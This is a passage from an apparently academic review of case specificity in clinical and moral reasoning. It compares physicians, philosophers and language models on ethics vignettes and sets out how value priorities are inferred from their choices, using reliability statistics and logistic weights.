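Medical educators found case-specific variation in the 1970s, when they tried to measure skill in diagnosis. Research groups at Michigan State University, where the psychologist Arthur Elstein worked, and at McMaster University in Canada observed doctors and students with people trained to act as patients. Norman (2005) describes the results in *Research in clinical reasoning*. Beginners and experts worked in much the same way, forming a few possible diagnoses within minutes and then looking for information that would confirm or exclude them, but the experts' early guesses were better. Success on one problem poorly predicted success on the next, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. Elstein called this "content specificity", though "case specificity" is now also common.

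By the Spearman-Brown formula, a test needs ten cases to reach a reliability of 0.80 if scores on different cases correlate at 0.3, and 36 cases if they correlate at 0.1. Written tests were no more consistent from case to case. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* describes paper simulations from the 1960s in which learners worked through a patient's problem step by step. Scores on different problems correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2, and experts disagreed about the best path through each problem.

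Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, reviewed three decades of this work and concluded that reasoning ability isn't a trait one can assign to a person. He writes that some people are undoubtedly better diagnosticians than others, but that doing well on one problem doesn't accurately predict doing well on another, even within a specialty. *Clinical Reasoning* reports little consistency even between problems with the same diagnosis. Eva compares this to a study of reading in which 56% of good readers did poorly on at least one of 11 tests and 58% of poor readers did especially well on at least one.

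In *Clinical competence* (2007), Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues found that students needed general problem-solving ability as well as specific knowledge, so gaps in knowledge couldn't be the whole explanation. In *How specific is case specificity?* (2006), Norman, Bordage and colleagues analysed an examination that asked several questions about each patient. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions about the same case. A candidate might answer the diagnosis question well and the treatment question badly for the same patient. This looks like case specificity only if the examiner asks one question per patient.

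Most moral vignettes come with only one question. If researchers also asked whether the woman's daughter should have a say, or whether the team should seek a court order, the doctors who agreed about the amputation might disagree on the answers. When each case has only one question, some of the variance that researchers attribute to the case may come from the question.

### Ethics examinations with simulated patients

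Case specificity in diagnosis might have little to do with ethics, since a doctor who knows much more about hearts than kidneys could still respect every patient's wishes equally. Singer and his colleagues in Ontario provided some of the first direct evidence on this question. They used the objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between stations and see a simulated patient at each while an examiner scores what they do.

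In *The ethics objective structured clinical examination*, Singer, Cohen and colleagues (1993) began with two ten-minute stations. In one, a daughter asked the doctor not to resuscitate her mother, who was competent and knew nothing of the request. In the other, a competent elderly woman with heart failure asked not to go back on a ventilator if she got worse. In *Evaluation of a multicenter ethics objective structured clinical examination*, Singer, Robb and colleagues then tested 66 students and 33 residents on six stations. The internal consistency was .46, which implies an average correlation between stations of only about .12. With that correlation, a reliability of .80 would require 29 stations.

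The next test was less reliable. *Performance-based assessment of clinical ethics using an objective structured clinical examination* (1996) reports on 88 final-year students who completed four stations about forgoing life-sustaining treatment. Reliability was .28, and reaching .80 would take an estimated 41 stations, or almost seven hours of testing. (The paper also gives an average correlation between stations of .07, which would imply a reliability of .23 and a need for 53 stations.) All four stations concerned the same kind of decision, so a mix of unrelated topics can't easily explain the low reliability.

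These examinations measured what students did, not what they thought was right. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the checklists, which differed from station to station, or from the examiners, whose agreement in the six-station test had a median of .675 and went as low as .30.

A test that scored people's reasons gave a much better result. In *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview*, Donnon and Oddone Paolucci (2008) interviewed 29 first-year medical students in Calgary about three vignettes. These concerned a doctor involved in an assisted suicide, a teenager with cancer who, like her mother, rejected chemotherapy, and relations with colleagues. Two judges assigned each student's reasoning to one of Kohlberg's first five stages. Differences between students accounted for 41.7% of the variance, student-by-vignette differences for 51.1%, and differences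 between the judges for almost none. The coefficient was .70 with three vignettes, and Donnon and Oddone Paolucci estimated that it would be .81 with six vignettes and one judge.

Six vignettes is far fewer than 41 stations, which makes some sense because the stage of a student's reasons should vary less from case to case than her conduct. But 29 students are too few for a precise estimate. The student-by-vignette figure is also hard to interpret. Each vignette was meant to measure a different attribute, and each student discussed it only once, so the figure combines differences between attributes, differences between cases and day-to-day variation in a student's answers.

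### Error, mixed values or attention to detail?

Generalizability theory counts respondent-by-case variance as error when the aim is to rank respondents. The term is slightly misleading, because this variance can be stable. The doctor's ratings of the amputation vignette average 5 instead of the expected 3.5, but the difference is an error only when those ratings are used to predict how she would rate other cases.

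The variance could also arise because the battery combines several values, which can produce a low alpha even when respondents have steady priorities. If so, grouping the vignettes by which values conflict in them should reduce the respondent-by-case variance. If it doesn't, either the respondents lack steady priorities or the vignettes are mislabelled.

Some philosophers would question whether a good respondent should answer different cases alike. Casuists decide a hard case by comparing it with clear ones. They might ask whether the feverish woman is more like a clear-headed adult, who may refuse any operation, or a delirious patient, whom doctors may treat without consent. A small difference in the facts can change which comparison fits best. Moral particularists go further and hold that the same feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. The pleasure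 an action gives someone is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. On this view, a doctor whose answers follow no general pattern may have noticed what is different about each patient.

But almost any inconsistency could be defended in this way, because irrelevant details produce case-specific answers too. Eva describes research in which a detail with no diagnostic value, such as a patient's being a banker, influenced how doctors diagnosed a later patient who shared it. That isn't the kind of sensitivity to particulars that particularists admire. A variance table would put both kinds in the same row, so it can't show which one a respondent has.

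### Changing one feature at a time

A researcher can distinguish between these readings by changing one feature of a vignette, stating beforehand whether the change should affect the answer, and repeating this across a set of matched cases.

For example, a researcher might take ten vignettes in which a patient refuses treatment and write two altered versions of each. In one version of the amputation vignette, the woman has no fever and has given the same reason all week. That should make a respondent more willing to accept her refusal. In the other, she still has the fever but is a retired banker instead of a retired bus driver, which should make no difference. Before anyone sees the answers, a panel reads every pair and records what effect, if any, the change ought to have. Each respondent then answers every version several times.

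For each vignette, the effect of the change is the difference between the two versions in the share of runs where the model accepts the refusal. If a model accepts it in 40% of runs when the woman has a fever and in 95% when she doesn't, the effect is 0.55. The researcher needs to run each version several times to avoid mistaking run-to-run variation for an effect.

Researchers need several matched cases because any single rewrite may introduce an unintended change. If removing confusion makes a respondent more willing to accept a refusal in all ten vignettes, an accident of wording is an unlikely explanation. If each effect were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go in the predicted direction about one time in a thousand. For irrelevant changes, researchers should check the size of each effect as well as the average, because making the character a banker might raise acceptance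 in one case and lower it in another.

The results point to different explanations:

| | Irrelevant changes have no effect | Irrelevant changes affect answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant changes affect answers** | Attention to the particulars | Sensitivity to details of all kinds |
| **Relevant changes have no effect** | A fixed rule or a stock answer | Error, or attention to the wrong details |

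The design can also test for mixed values by changing a feature that bears on only one value. If a doctor's unusual answers come from giving justice a lot of weight, she should react more strongly than her colleagues when the operation would take the last free theatre from another patient, but not when the woman's fever disappears.

A particularist might object that nobody can say in advance which features are relevant, because that depends on the rest of the case. The objection is fair if the panel declares occupation irrelevant everywhere, since a pianist who refuses to lose a hand has a reason that a banker lacks. The panel can avoid a general rule by judging each pair separately after reading the whole vignette, and setting aside the pairs on which its members disagree. It must make these judgements before seeing the answers, so that it can't count every change that affected the answers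 as relevant.

### Different arguments for the same case

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models apply a single ethical theory consistently when a prompt changes slightly. They wrote four scenarios: lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband, dividing a library budget, choosing between two hospital programmes, and dismissing a remorseful employee. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the language of deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism, and virtue ethics (which looks at the character of the person acting). GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, all small models by current standards, each answered the 36 prompts. With Gemini's help, the researchers translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions.

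The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, is for the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across the whole experiment, the tables add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or 18%: nine under deontology, seven under utilitarianism and three under virtue ethics.

Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts differed in more than phrasing. One deontological prompt about the mother described lying as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and ended with "Is this morally correct?" Another described telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her, and ended with the same question. So "this" meant lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second, and the duties were different too.

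The utilitarian prompts about the library described different consequences. According to one, funding small rural branches would do more good than adding convenience for people in the city. According to another, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A utilitarian should therefore favour small branches more in the first case than in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that the models adjusted their answers to the utilities implied by the prompts, but still count the resulting conflicts as inconsistency.

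Some of the contradictions also seem to come from the translation into logic. In one example, Llama gave two hedged answers about the mother. One concluded that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and the other that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. The researchers judged these inconsistent because the first describes a state of affairs and the second an obligation, but most readers would probably consider them the same non-committal answer.

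Some of the 19 may be real inconsistencies. For example, the researchers read one Llama answer about the library as making equal distribution obligatory and another as making it optional. But the experiment didn't include changes that clearly should have affected the answers, to compare with those that shouldn't have. The researchers also report only one answer to each prompt, so some of the conflicts could be variation between runs of the same prompt.

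### Adding the patient's background

In a much larger experiment, researchers gave nine language models 100 clinical scenarios, each with a yes/no choice between two conflicting ethical principles. The models answered each scenario as written and with each of 53 sociodemographic details added about the people involved, such as a high income or membership of a marginalized group. The researchers ran every combination ten times, which produced about half a million answers.

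All nine models changed some of their choices when the scenario included such details, and none was consistent across all the scenarios. Details indicating a high income led to more utilitarian choices and fewer that favoured beneficence or nonmaleficence. Details indicating a marginalized group led to more choices that favoured autonomy.

This comes closer to the test described above, because the researchers changed one detail at a time, repeated each question and used many cases. Shifts in the same direction across so many scenarios are hard to explain as run-to-run variation or as attention to particulars. A doctor might have reason to consider a patient's income when a drug is expensive, but not to give less weight to avoiding harm whenever a patient is rich.

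Still, some of the details may have been relevant to some of the scenarios. A patient from a group that doctors have often treated without proper consent may have a stronger claim to make her own decision, so a model that gave more weight to autonomy there could be responding sensibly. To find out, someone would have to judge the relevance of each of the 53 details to each of the 100 scenarios. That would take 5,300 judgements, though a random sample of a few hundred would probably be enough. The researchers report that every model's shift was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with so many answers even a small shift could be significant.

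### Familiar answers to altered cases

Models could also make the opposite error and give a familiar answer after the decisive fact has changed. Suppose a researcher rewrites the Heinz dilemma so that the pharmacist offers the drug for free. Heinz now has no reason to steal it, but a model trained on many discussions of the original might still argue that a life matters more than property. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* attributes some of the models' difficulties with medical problems to inflexibility, though its subject is clinical reasoning, not ethics.

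The reliability statistics covered so far would not detect this failure and might even be higher because of it. A model with a stock answer gives that answer on every run and under most rewordings. If all the models tested had learned the same stock answers, they would also agree with each other, and the respondent-by-case variance would be close to zero. The problem would show up only in a version of the case where the usual answer is clearly wrong.

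Many batteries use well-known dilemmas, for which researchers should most expect stock answers. For each famous case, a researcher could add a version that looks almost the same but has an obvious and different answer. If a model gets those versions right, its answers to the originals are less likely to be stock ones. Kasat and colleagues could have tested their claim of rigid reasoning this way.

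## Vignette studies of doctors and other professionals

If a value influences a doctor's answers to vignettes, her own account of what she values should help predict those answers. Researchers can test this by asking about values separately, without mentioning a case, and comparing the two sets of responses. Page (2012) did this with medical scenarios in *The four principles*.

### Weighing principles in pairs

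Page started from the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress and added confidentiality and truth-telling, which their framework treats as parts of autonomy. She described each of the six principles in general terms and presented them to participants in all 15 possible pairs. For each pair, participants chose the more important principle and rated how strongly they preferred it, on a scale up to 9.

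A technique called the Analytic Hierarchy Process turns these comparisons into weights. Let $a_{ij}$ be how many times more important a person considers principle $i$ than principle $j$. If she is perfectly consistent, each $a_{ij}$ is the ratio of two weights, $w_i/w_j$, so for $n$ principles

$$\sum_j a_{ij} w_j = n\,w_i.$$

For example, someone who rates nonmaleficence twice as important as autonomy, and autonomy twice as important as truth-telling, should rate nonmaleficence four times as important as truth-telling. With only these three principles, the weights would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Most people's answers aren't perfectly consistent, so the method replaces $n$ with the larger number $\lambda$ that lets the equation hold. The gap between $\lambda$ and $n$ measures the inconsistency.

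Page's participants were quite inconsistent, averaging .32 on a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random answers. The method's inventor recommends no more than .10. But leaving out the most inconsistent people didn't change the average weights.

The participants had already read four scenarios about a dispute over IVF, a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses, a doctor whose right to confidentiality conflicted with the safety of his future patients, and a patient who wanted to end their life. They rated on seven-point scales how ethical the action in each scenario was and whether they would do the same. The last four columns of the table give the correlation between the weight people gave a principle and how ethical they considered the action.

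| Principle | Average weight | IVF | Transfusion | Confidentiality | End of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | .25 | .11 | .11 | .01 | −.02 |
| Justice | .16 | .01 | −.03 | −.07 | .01 |
| Autonomy | .16 | −.04 | −.01 | −.01 | .12 |
| Confidentiality | .16 | .00 | −.15 | .07 | .00 |
| Beneficence | .15 | .01 | .06 | .12 | −.06 |
| Truth-telling | .12 | −.17 | .00 | −.14 | −.05 |

None of the 24 correlations was statistically significant, and Page found the same for what people said they would do. She concludes that people say they value these principles but don't use them directly when making decisions, and she questions how useful the principles are to clinicians.

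But the participants were 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland, not clinicians. Their average age was 21.5, and they took part to fulfil a course requirement. Some may never have weighed beneficence against confidentiality before. Doctors who have spent years making such decisions might have more settled priorities and follow them more closely in their answers.

Page also describes a study in which Landau and Osmo asked Israeli social workers to rank twelve principles. The largest group, 45%, put protection of life first, but there was little consensus about the rankings. The social workers also weighted the principles differently from case to case, which fits Page's result better than it fits the idea of a fixed ranking.

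### Could four scenarios have shown a relation?

With 94 participants, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be significant. If the weights and the judgements were unrelated, chance would typically produce correlations of about .10, positive or negative, and the typical size in Page's table is .08. A strong relation would probably have shown up in the table.

A moderate one could have escaped notice, because each correlation depends on a single rating of a single case. Unreliable measurements weaken correlations according to the formula

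$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Suppose the weights have a reliability of .70, which is generous given how inconsistent the comparisons were. A single rating is a much poorer measure of someone's general tendency to favour a principle. If its reliability is .14, the average correlation between the everyday scenarios in the Tehran study, a true correlation of .50 would appear as .16 and a true correlation of .30 as .09. Averaging the ratings of 20 scenarios that test the same principle would raise these figures to .37 and .22.

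Averaging Page's four scenarios wouldn't have achieved this, because they involve different conflicts. The same principle can also support opposite answers. In the transfusion case, one student might defend the parents' refusal out of respect for their autonomy, while another might oppose it because they think autonomy belongs to the child, who hasn't decided anything. If such students were equally common, the correlation would be zero even though they had all used the principle.

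Page thinks the conflicts were probably clear enough, because bioethicists use at least one of the cases as a standard example. She also suggests that the details of a case may change how much weight people give each principle. If they do, general weights would predict individual judgements poorly even in a much larger study.

### Moral foundations in American physicians

A survey of practising physicians found a clearer relation. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues hold that moral reasoning follows gut reactions, which they sort into five "moral foundations": harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (the sense that some acts degrade or contaminate the body). *“Righteous Minds” in Health Care* (Tilburt, James and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of giving the standard questionnaire on these foundations to a random sample of US physicians in 2009, of whom 1,032 responded.

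The questionnaire has six items for each foundation. The physicians also said whether they had no moral objection, some objection or a strong objection to each of two practices: abortion because the fetus has a chromosomal defect, and helping a terminally ill patient to hasten death. Tilburt and colleagues scored these answers 0, 1 and 2. Each coefficient below is the change in objection score associated with a one-point increase on a foundation's 0–5 scale, holding the other foundations constant. The "adjusted" columns also control for age, gender, religious attendance and political ideology.

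| Foundation | Alpha | Abortion | Abortion, adjusted | Hastening death | Hastening death, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | .57 | .04 | .08 | .07 | .10 |
| Fairness | .62 | −.21* | −.08 | −.11 | −.03 |
| Loyalty | .62 | .03 | .01 | −.03 | −.05 |
| Authority | .67 | −.13* | −.12* | −.06 | −.07 |
| Sanctity | .83 | .34* | .14* | .31* | .17* |

An asterisk means p < .01. Only sanctity predicted objections to both practices. A physician whose sanctity score was one standard deviation above average objected to each practice by about half a standard deviation more than a physician with an average score. With the adjustments, the difference fell to between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. Tilburt and colleagues don't report how much of the variance in objections the five foundations together explained.

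It is surprising that the harm scale predicted neither objection, because one of its items is the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being. The scale's low alpha may partly explain this. An alpha of .57 with six items implies an average correlation between items of only about .18, so the items may differ too much for the whole scale to predict an objection that some of them predict individually.

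The sanctity scale partly measures religious belief, because one item asks whether it matters that someone acts in a way God would approve of. Among physicians who never attended religious services, an extra point on the scale was associated with only .05 more objection to abortion, which could be chance. Among the most frequent attenders, it was associated with .26 more. The scale therefore seems to predict views on abortion mainly among religious physicians, and it is hard to say whether a value separate from religious belief is responsible.

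Tilburt and colleagues had the advantage of eleven times as many participants as Page. They also asked about practices in general, so the details of particular cases couldn't influence the answers. But a physician who strongly objects to helping patients die might still make exceptions, and the survey can't show how often.

### Values and judgements of capacity

In *Medical decision-making capacity* (2014), Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues surveyed Swiss physicians about how they assess whether patients can make their own decisions. In a second survey, published in 2015, the group examined whether physicians' personal values were related to the standards they apply.

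The survey distinguished two standards for judging capacity. Under a risk-relative standard, a physician demands stronger evidence of capacity when more is at stake. In the amputation vignette, such a physician might accept the feverish woman's consent to surgery but not her refusal, because refusing will probably kill her. A physician with an equal standard would apply the same test to both decisions.

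Physicians who put more value on achievement, control over resources, their public image and not upsetting other people were more likely to use risk-relative standards. Those who emphasised pleasure, obedience to rules and concern for everyone's welfare were more likely to use equal standards. The researchers make the fairly modest claim that the influence of personal values is of some significance. About a quarter of respondents didn't recognise that their values affected their assessments.

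This survey didn't measure a gap between the values doctors profess and the decisions they make at the bedside, though later papers cite it for one. The physicians reported both their values and their standards in a questionnaire, and the main finding was that the two were related. The quarter who didn't recognise the influence may lack insight into their own judgements, but this doesn't mean they acted against their values. Mroz et al. (2024), in *Associations between physicians personal preferences for end of life decisions*, note that the care physicians want for themselves at the end of life isn't always the care they provide, but this is a different comparison, because a doctor can properly offer a patient care that differs from what she would want for herself.

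### Philosophers and the order of cases

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of hypothetical cases affects the answers of professional ethicists, who might be expected to answer most consistently because they think about such cases for a living. In the best-known pair, someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it towards one person (Switch) or by pushing one person into its path (Push).

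People tend to condemn Push whichever case they read first. They often accept Switch if they read it first, but judge it more harshly after reading Push. Philosophers showed order effects about as large as those of two comparison groups. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that order shifted philosophers' answers on the trolley pair by 19 percentage points, and by 25 points among those with a PhD and a background in ethics. The difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance.

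The order of the vignettes also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Afterwards, 62% of those who had read Switch first endorsed this doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Some participants read Drop, in which the victim falls through a trapdoor, instead of Push.

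On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, Switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push and Drop changed less, by 0.3 and 0.5 points. The extra instructions roughly doubled the time people took to answer, but the order effects were no smaller, and philosophers were no less affected than other academics.

The experiment also included a choice between two emergency programmes. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A saves 200 for certain, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Both save 200 people on average. When the options described how many people would die instead of how many would be saved, far more participants chose the risky programme:

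| First scenario | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the risky programme | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics choosing the risky programme | 43% | 83% |

Each philosopher first saw a randomly chosen wording. The 47-point gap therefore implies that at least about 47% of them would have chosen differently if they had started with the other wording.

The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had stable opinions about them. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated both trolley cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. The figures for other philosophers were 42% and 52%. The order effect was larger among the specialists, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

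The effect on principles didn't appear again. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at almost the same rate in both orders, 59% and 62%. Order clearly affects judgements about some cases, but the evidence that it also affects philosophers' principles is mixed.

### Were the philosophers treated fairly?

One objection is that the two descriptions of the emergency programmes aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and likewise treat the number who will die as a minimum. It would then be reasonable to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. But this reasoning should apply regardless of the order of the two versions, and in the experiment people's second answers moved towards the answers others had given to the opposite wording. Experts on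 framing effects should also know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini criticises the first experiment and a similar one by other researchers for using famous cases. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years has a different task from someone meeting it for the first time, so their answers aren't directly comparable. Rini also distinguishes between having better intuitions and making better use of them. Philosophers might have the same unstable first reactions as everyone else but discard them before building a theory.

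For this, Rini draws on John Rawls's 1951 account of considered judgements. These are confident, stable over time and shared by different judges, and they concern cases that aren't especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life. She argues that the experiments probably captured fleeting or uncertain reactions instead. She accepts that there would still be a problem if philosophers couldn't tell the two apart. The later experiment suggests that they sometimes can't, since order affected the 40% who reported stable opinions about the trolley problem no less than it affected the others. But that comparison involved fewer people, so it could have missed a modest advantage for those with stable opinions.

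Rawls's conditions also count against many vignette batteries. A battery of close dilemmas like those in VALUEPRISM deliberately uses difficult cases on which judges disagree, so it doesn't measure doctors' considered judgement in Rawls's sense.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested whether expertise protects against some biases and not others. They gave moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, each with a different framing effect. In one, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Half the participants read that this would save the swimmers, and the other half that it would kill the fisherman. Over all five scenarios combined, framing influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so.

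Only lay people showed a significant effect in the shark case, and Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a genuine advantage for the philosophers. When Schwitzgebel asked, Wiegmann acknowledged that correcting for multiple comparisons would make the shark result non-significant, though he expects it to replicate. Framing clearly affected philosophers' judgements in the emergency programmes case, the most famous of the five. Even if expertise helps in some cases, nobody can yet predict which ones.

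When a doctor works through 50 vignettes, each case can influence the answer to the next. This can't happen to a model that starts a new conversation for every vignette. If all the doctors read the cases in the same order, that order alone could cause some of the difference between their answers and the model's. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each doctor the cases in a different random order.

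### Twelve physicians and three models

*Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with GPT-4 (the 0125-preview version), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, all now superseded. Each model wrote 416 multiple-choice questions on topics from the ethics manual of the American College of Physicians, then answered all 1,248. Twelve physicians from various specialties and countries answered a random tenth of them.

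Pairs of physicians agreed on 55.9% of answers, and physicians and models agreed on 57.9%, so a physician was about as likely to agree with a model as with another physician. Models agreed with one another on 76.8%, counting only questions that another model had written.

Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' higher agreement could make them useful consultants on ambiguous cases. But the models wrote the questions, which may have favoured them. Agreement rose to between 81% and 84% when a model answered its own questions, so having the same training as the question writer seems to help. A fairer comparison would also include questions written by physicians. The raw percentages also don't correct for chance agreement, which depends on the number of options and how often respondents chose each one.

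### How reliable doctors can disagree

An agreement rate of 56% doesn't mean that the individual physicians were inconsistent. Take two doctors who match on 56% of a long series of yes/no vignettes. They may both have firm views that differ on the other 44%, in which case each would give exactly the same answers next month. Or they may have the same view of every case but sometimes give the opposite answer by accident. If each does this with probability $e$, they match whenever both or neither of them slips:

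$$P(\text{match}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

This equals .56 when $e$ is about .33. Each doctor would then also match her own earlier answers only 56% of the time.

A researcher can tell these explanations apart only by asking each doctor the same questions twice, which Soffer and colleagues don't report doing. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, participants reversed 14% of their judgements within about a week. Two people with identical views who changed their answers that often would agree about 86% of the time. If physicians are about as consistent, most of the disagreement in Soffer's panel came from real differences of opinion. The comparison is rough because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants were members of the public and their dilemmas had a different answer format.

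Real differences of opinion don't show that some of the physicians reasoned badly. Physicians in different countries work under different laws and may reasonably give different weights to privacy or family involvement. Soffer and colleagues raise the possibility that several conflicting values are equally fundamental, so that some cases have more than one defensible answer.

### Forty-four cases about autonomy

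*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) found much more agreement between physicians. The researchers wrote 44 yes/no cases about patient autonomy at the Mayo Clinic and gave them to five physicians and three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5. Kappa was .77 among the physicians and .73 among the models. With only two possible answers, a kappa of .77 means pairs of physicians agreed on at least 88% of cases.

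The cases probably explain much of the difference from the earlier study. In one, nine-year-old Rachel breaks her elbow at school, and her teacher takes her to hospital. The question is whether the surgeon can proceed with an operation that isn't urgent. Normally the surgeon needs a parent's consent, so most physicians know the answer. Soffer and colleagues instead asked for ethically ambiguous questions. Agreement among physicians therefore depends heavily on which cases a researcher chooses.

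The models agreed with each other about as much as the physicians agreed with each other, but the models often disagreed with the physicians. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer on 27 of the 44 cases, Llama on 26 and Gemini on 22. The kappas were .32, .14 and 0, so Gemini's agreement with the physicians was no better than chance.

Mugu and colleagues then kept revising their prompts until they could not reduce the disagreements any further. The models then matched the physicians on 38 to 40 of the 44 cases, with kappas of .73 to .82. But the researchers revised the prompts and measured the improvement on the same cases, so the new scores don't show how the models would do on others. Some revisions also changed the question. At first, Gemini said that Rachel's surgeon could proceed because the operation was in her interest. The revised prompt asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary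 consent and authority", and Gemini said no. That wording points to the issue that decides the case, which a useful adviser would need to notice without help.

### Why agreement between models doesn't show that they are right

Agreement is good evidence of a correct answer only if the respondents would make different mistakes. The first set of answers in the Mayo study suggests that these models made many of the same mistakes. If the models had departed from the physicians' majority independently of one another, any two would have matched on only about half the cases. A kappa of .73 means they matched on at least 86% on average. When one model departed from the physicians' majority, the others usually did too.

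Models can make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping text, share a bias towards one answer, or misread a question in the same way. In Rachel's case, Gemini treated "Can the surgeon proceed?" as a question about whether the operation was medically sensible, and other models could easily have done the same. Three models that made this mistake would agree perfectly, and a fourth with similar training would add little further evidence.

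The same caution applies to the physicians. Five colleagues may share their institution's habits as well as its expertise, and a majority of them can be wrong. To find out which side is right, a researcher has to look at the reasons. In Rachel's case, the operation can wait until someone has reached her parents, so the surgeon has good reason not to proceed without their consent.

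## Inferring value priorities from choices

Page asked her participants how much they valued each principle, and their answers didn't predict how they judged her cases. A researcher can also collect judgements about cases and calculate which weights on the values best explain them. Economists call priorities inferred this way "revealed preferences". If a shopper regularly pays more for free-range eggs, an economist can estimate how much animal welfare is worth to her without asking her.

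Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM, a battery of 50 clinical dilemmas, to infer language models' value priorities from their choices. The first version of their paper, *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, compared 12 models with 20 physicians. The revised version keeps the models' answers from January 2026 but uses a panel of 25 physicians, 17 of whom were also on the first panel. It adds an analysis with new tags for the cases, three other ways of estimating the weights, and a rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first version called the physicians' combined answers a "consensus", although the physicians agreed with each other not much more than chance would predict (kappa 0.244). The revised version more cautiously calls the combined answers a "pooled physician profile".

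### From choices to weights

GPT-5.2 proposed tags for whether each choice promotes, violates or is neutral towards each principle, and the physicians who reviewed the cases could correct the tags. Neither choice is allowed to be better on every principle, so the respondent always has to give something up. Eighteen cases involve all four principles, 21 involve three and 11 involve two.

The probability $p$ that a respondent picks Choice 1 depends on the differences $\Delta$ between the tags of Choice 1 and those of Choice 2, and on the respondent's weights $w$:

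$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_A\Delta_A + w_B\Delta_B + w_N\Delta_N + w_J\Delta_J,$$

where the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. This is a logistic model, a standard way of relating a yes/no outcome to several influences.

Suppose a patient in a psychiatric emergency wants to go home, and his doctor can either detain him (Choice 1) or discharge him (Choice 2). Detaining him promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence, while discharging him promotes autonomy and justice. The differences are −1, +1, +1 and −1. For a respondent whose weights are 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the right-hand side is

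$$-0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 - 0.1 = -0.4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.4}} \approx 0.40.$$

This respondent would detain the patient 40% of the time.

The researcher estimates the four weights from the observed choices, using software to find the weights that make those choices most probable across all 50 cases. The data for each case are the number of times a language model picked Choice 1 in ten runs, or a physician's single choice.

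A single case cannot show how much weight a respondent gives to each principle. A respondent who discharges the psychiatric patient might do so out of concern for the patient's autonomy or for justice. The most direct evidence of which matters more comes from cases where those two principles favour different choices, and VALUEPRISM has 17 of them. It has 28 that set autonomy against nonmaleficence but only 12 that set nonmaleficence against justice, so the amount of direct evidence varies widely between comparisons.

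The equation's tags also give the direction of an effect but not its size, so an extra hour in hospital and a month of detention could both count as violating autonomy. The weights are the same in every case, though most doctors would give a refusal less weight if the patient was delirious. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure whether models adjust for things like a patient's capacity to decide.

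### From weights to a profile

The fitted weights can be any size, and some can be negative. To make them easier to compare, Chandak and colleagues convert them into shares that add up to 1:

$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp(w_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u/T)}.$$

Chandak and colleagues set $T$ to a constant 0.262. Language models use the same formula to pick their next word, but this $T$ is separate from the sampling temperature, which was 1.0 when the models ran.

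For the respondent in the example, the shares are about 0.76, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.05. Autonomy made up 57% of the total weight before the conversion and makes up 76% of the profile after it, so the conversion increased the differences between the shares. With $T = 1$ it would have reduced them, and autonomy's share would be 38%.

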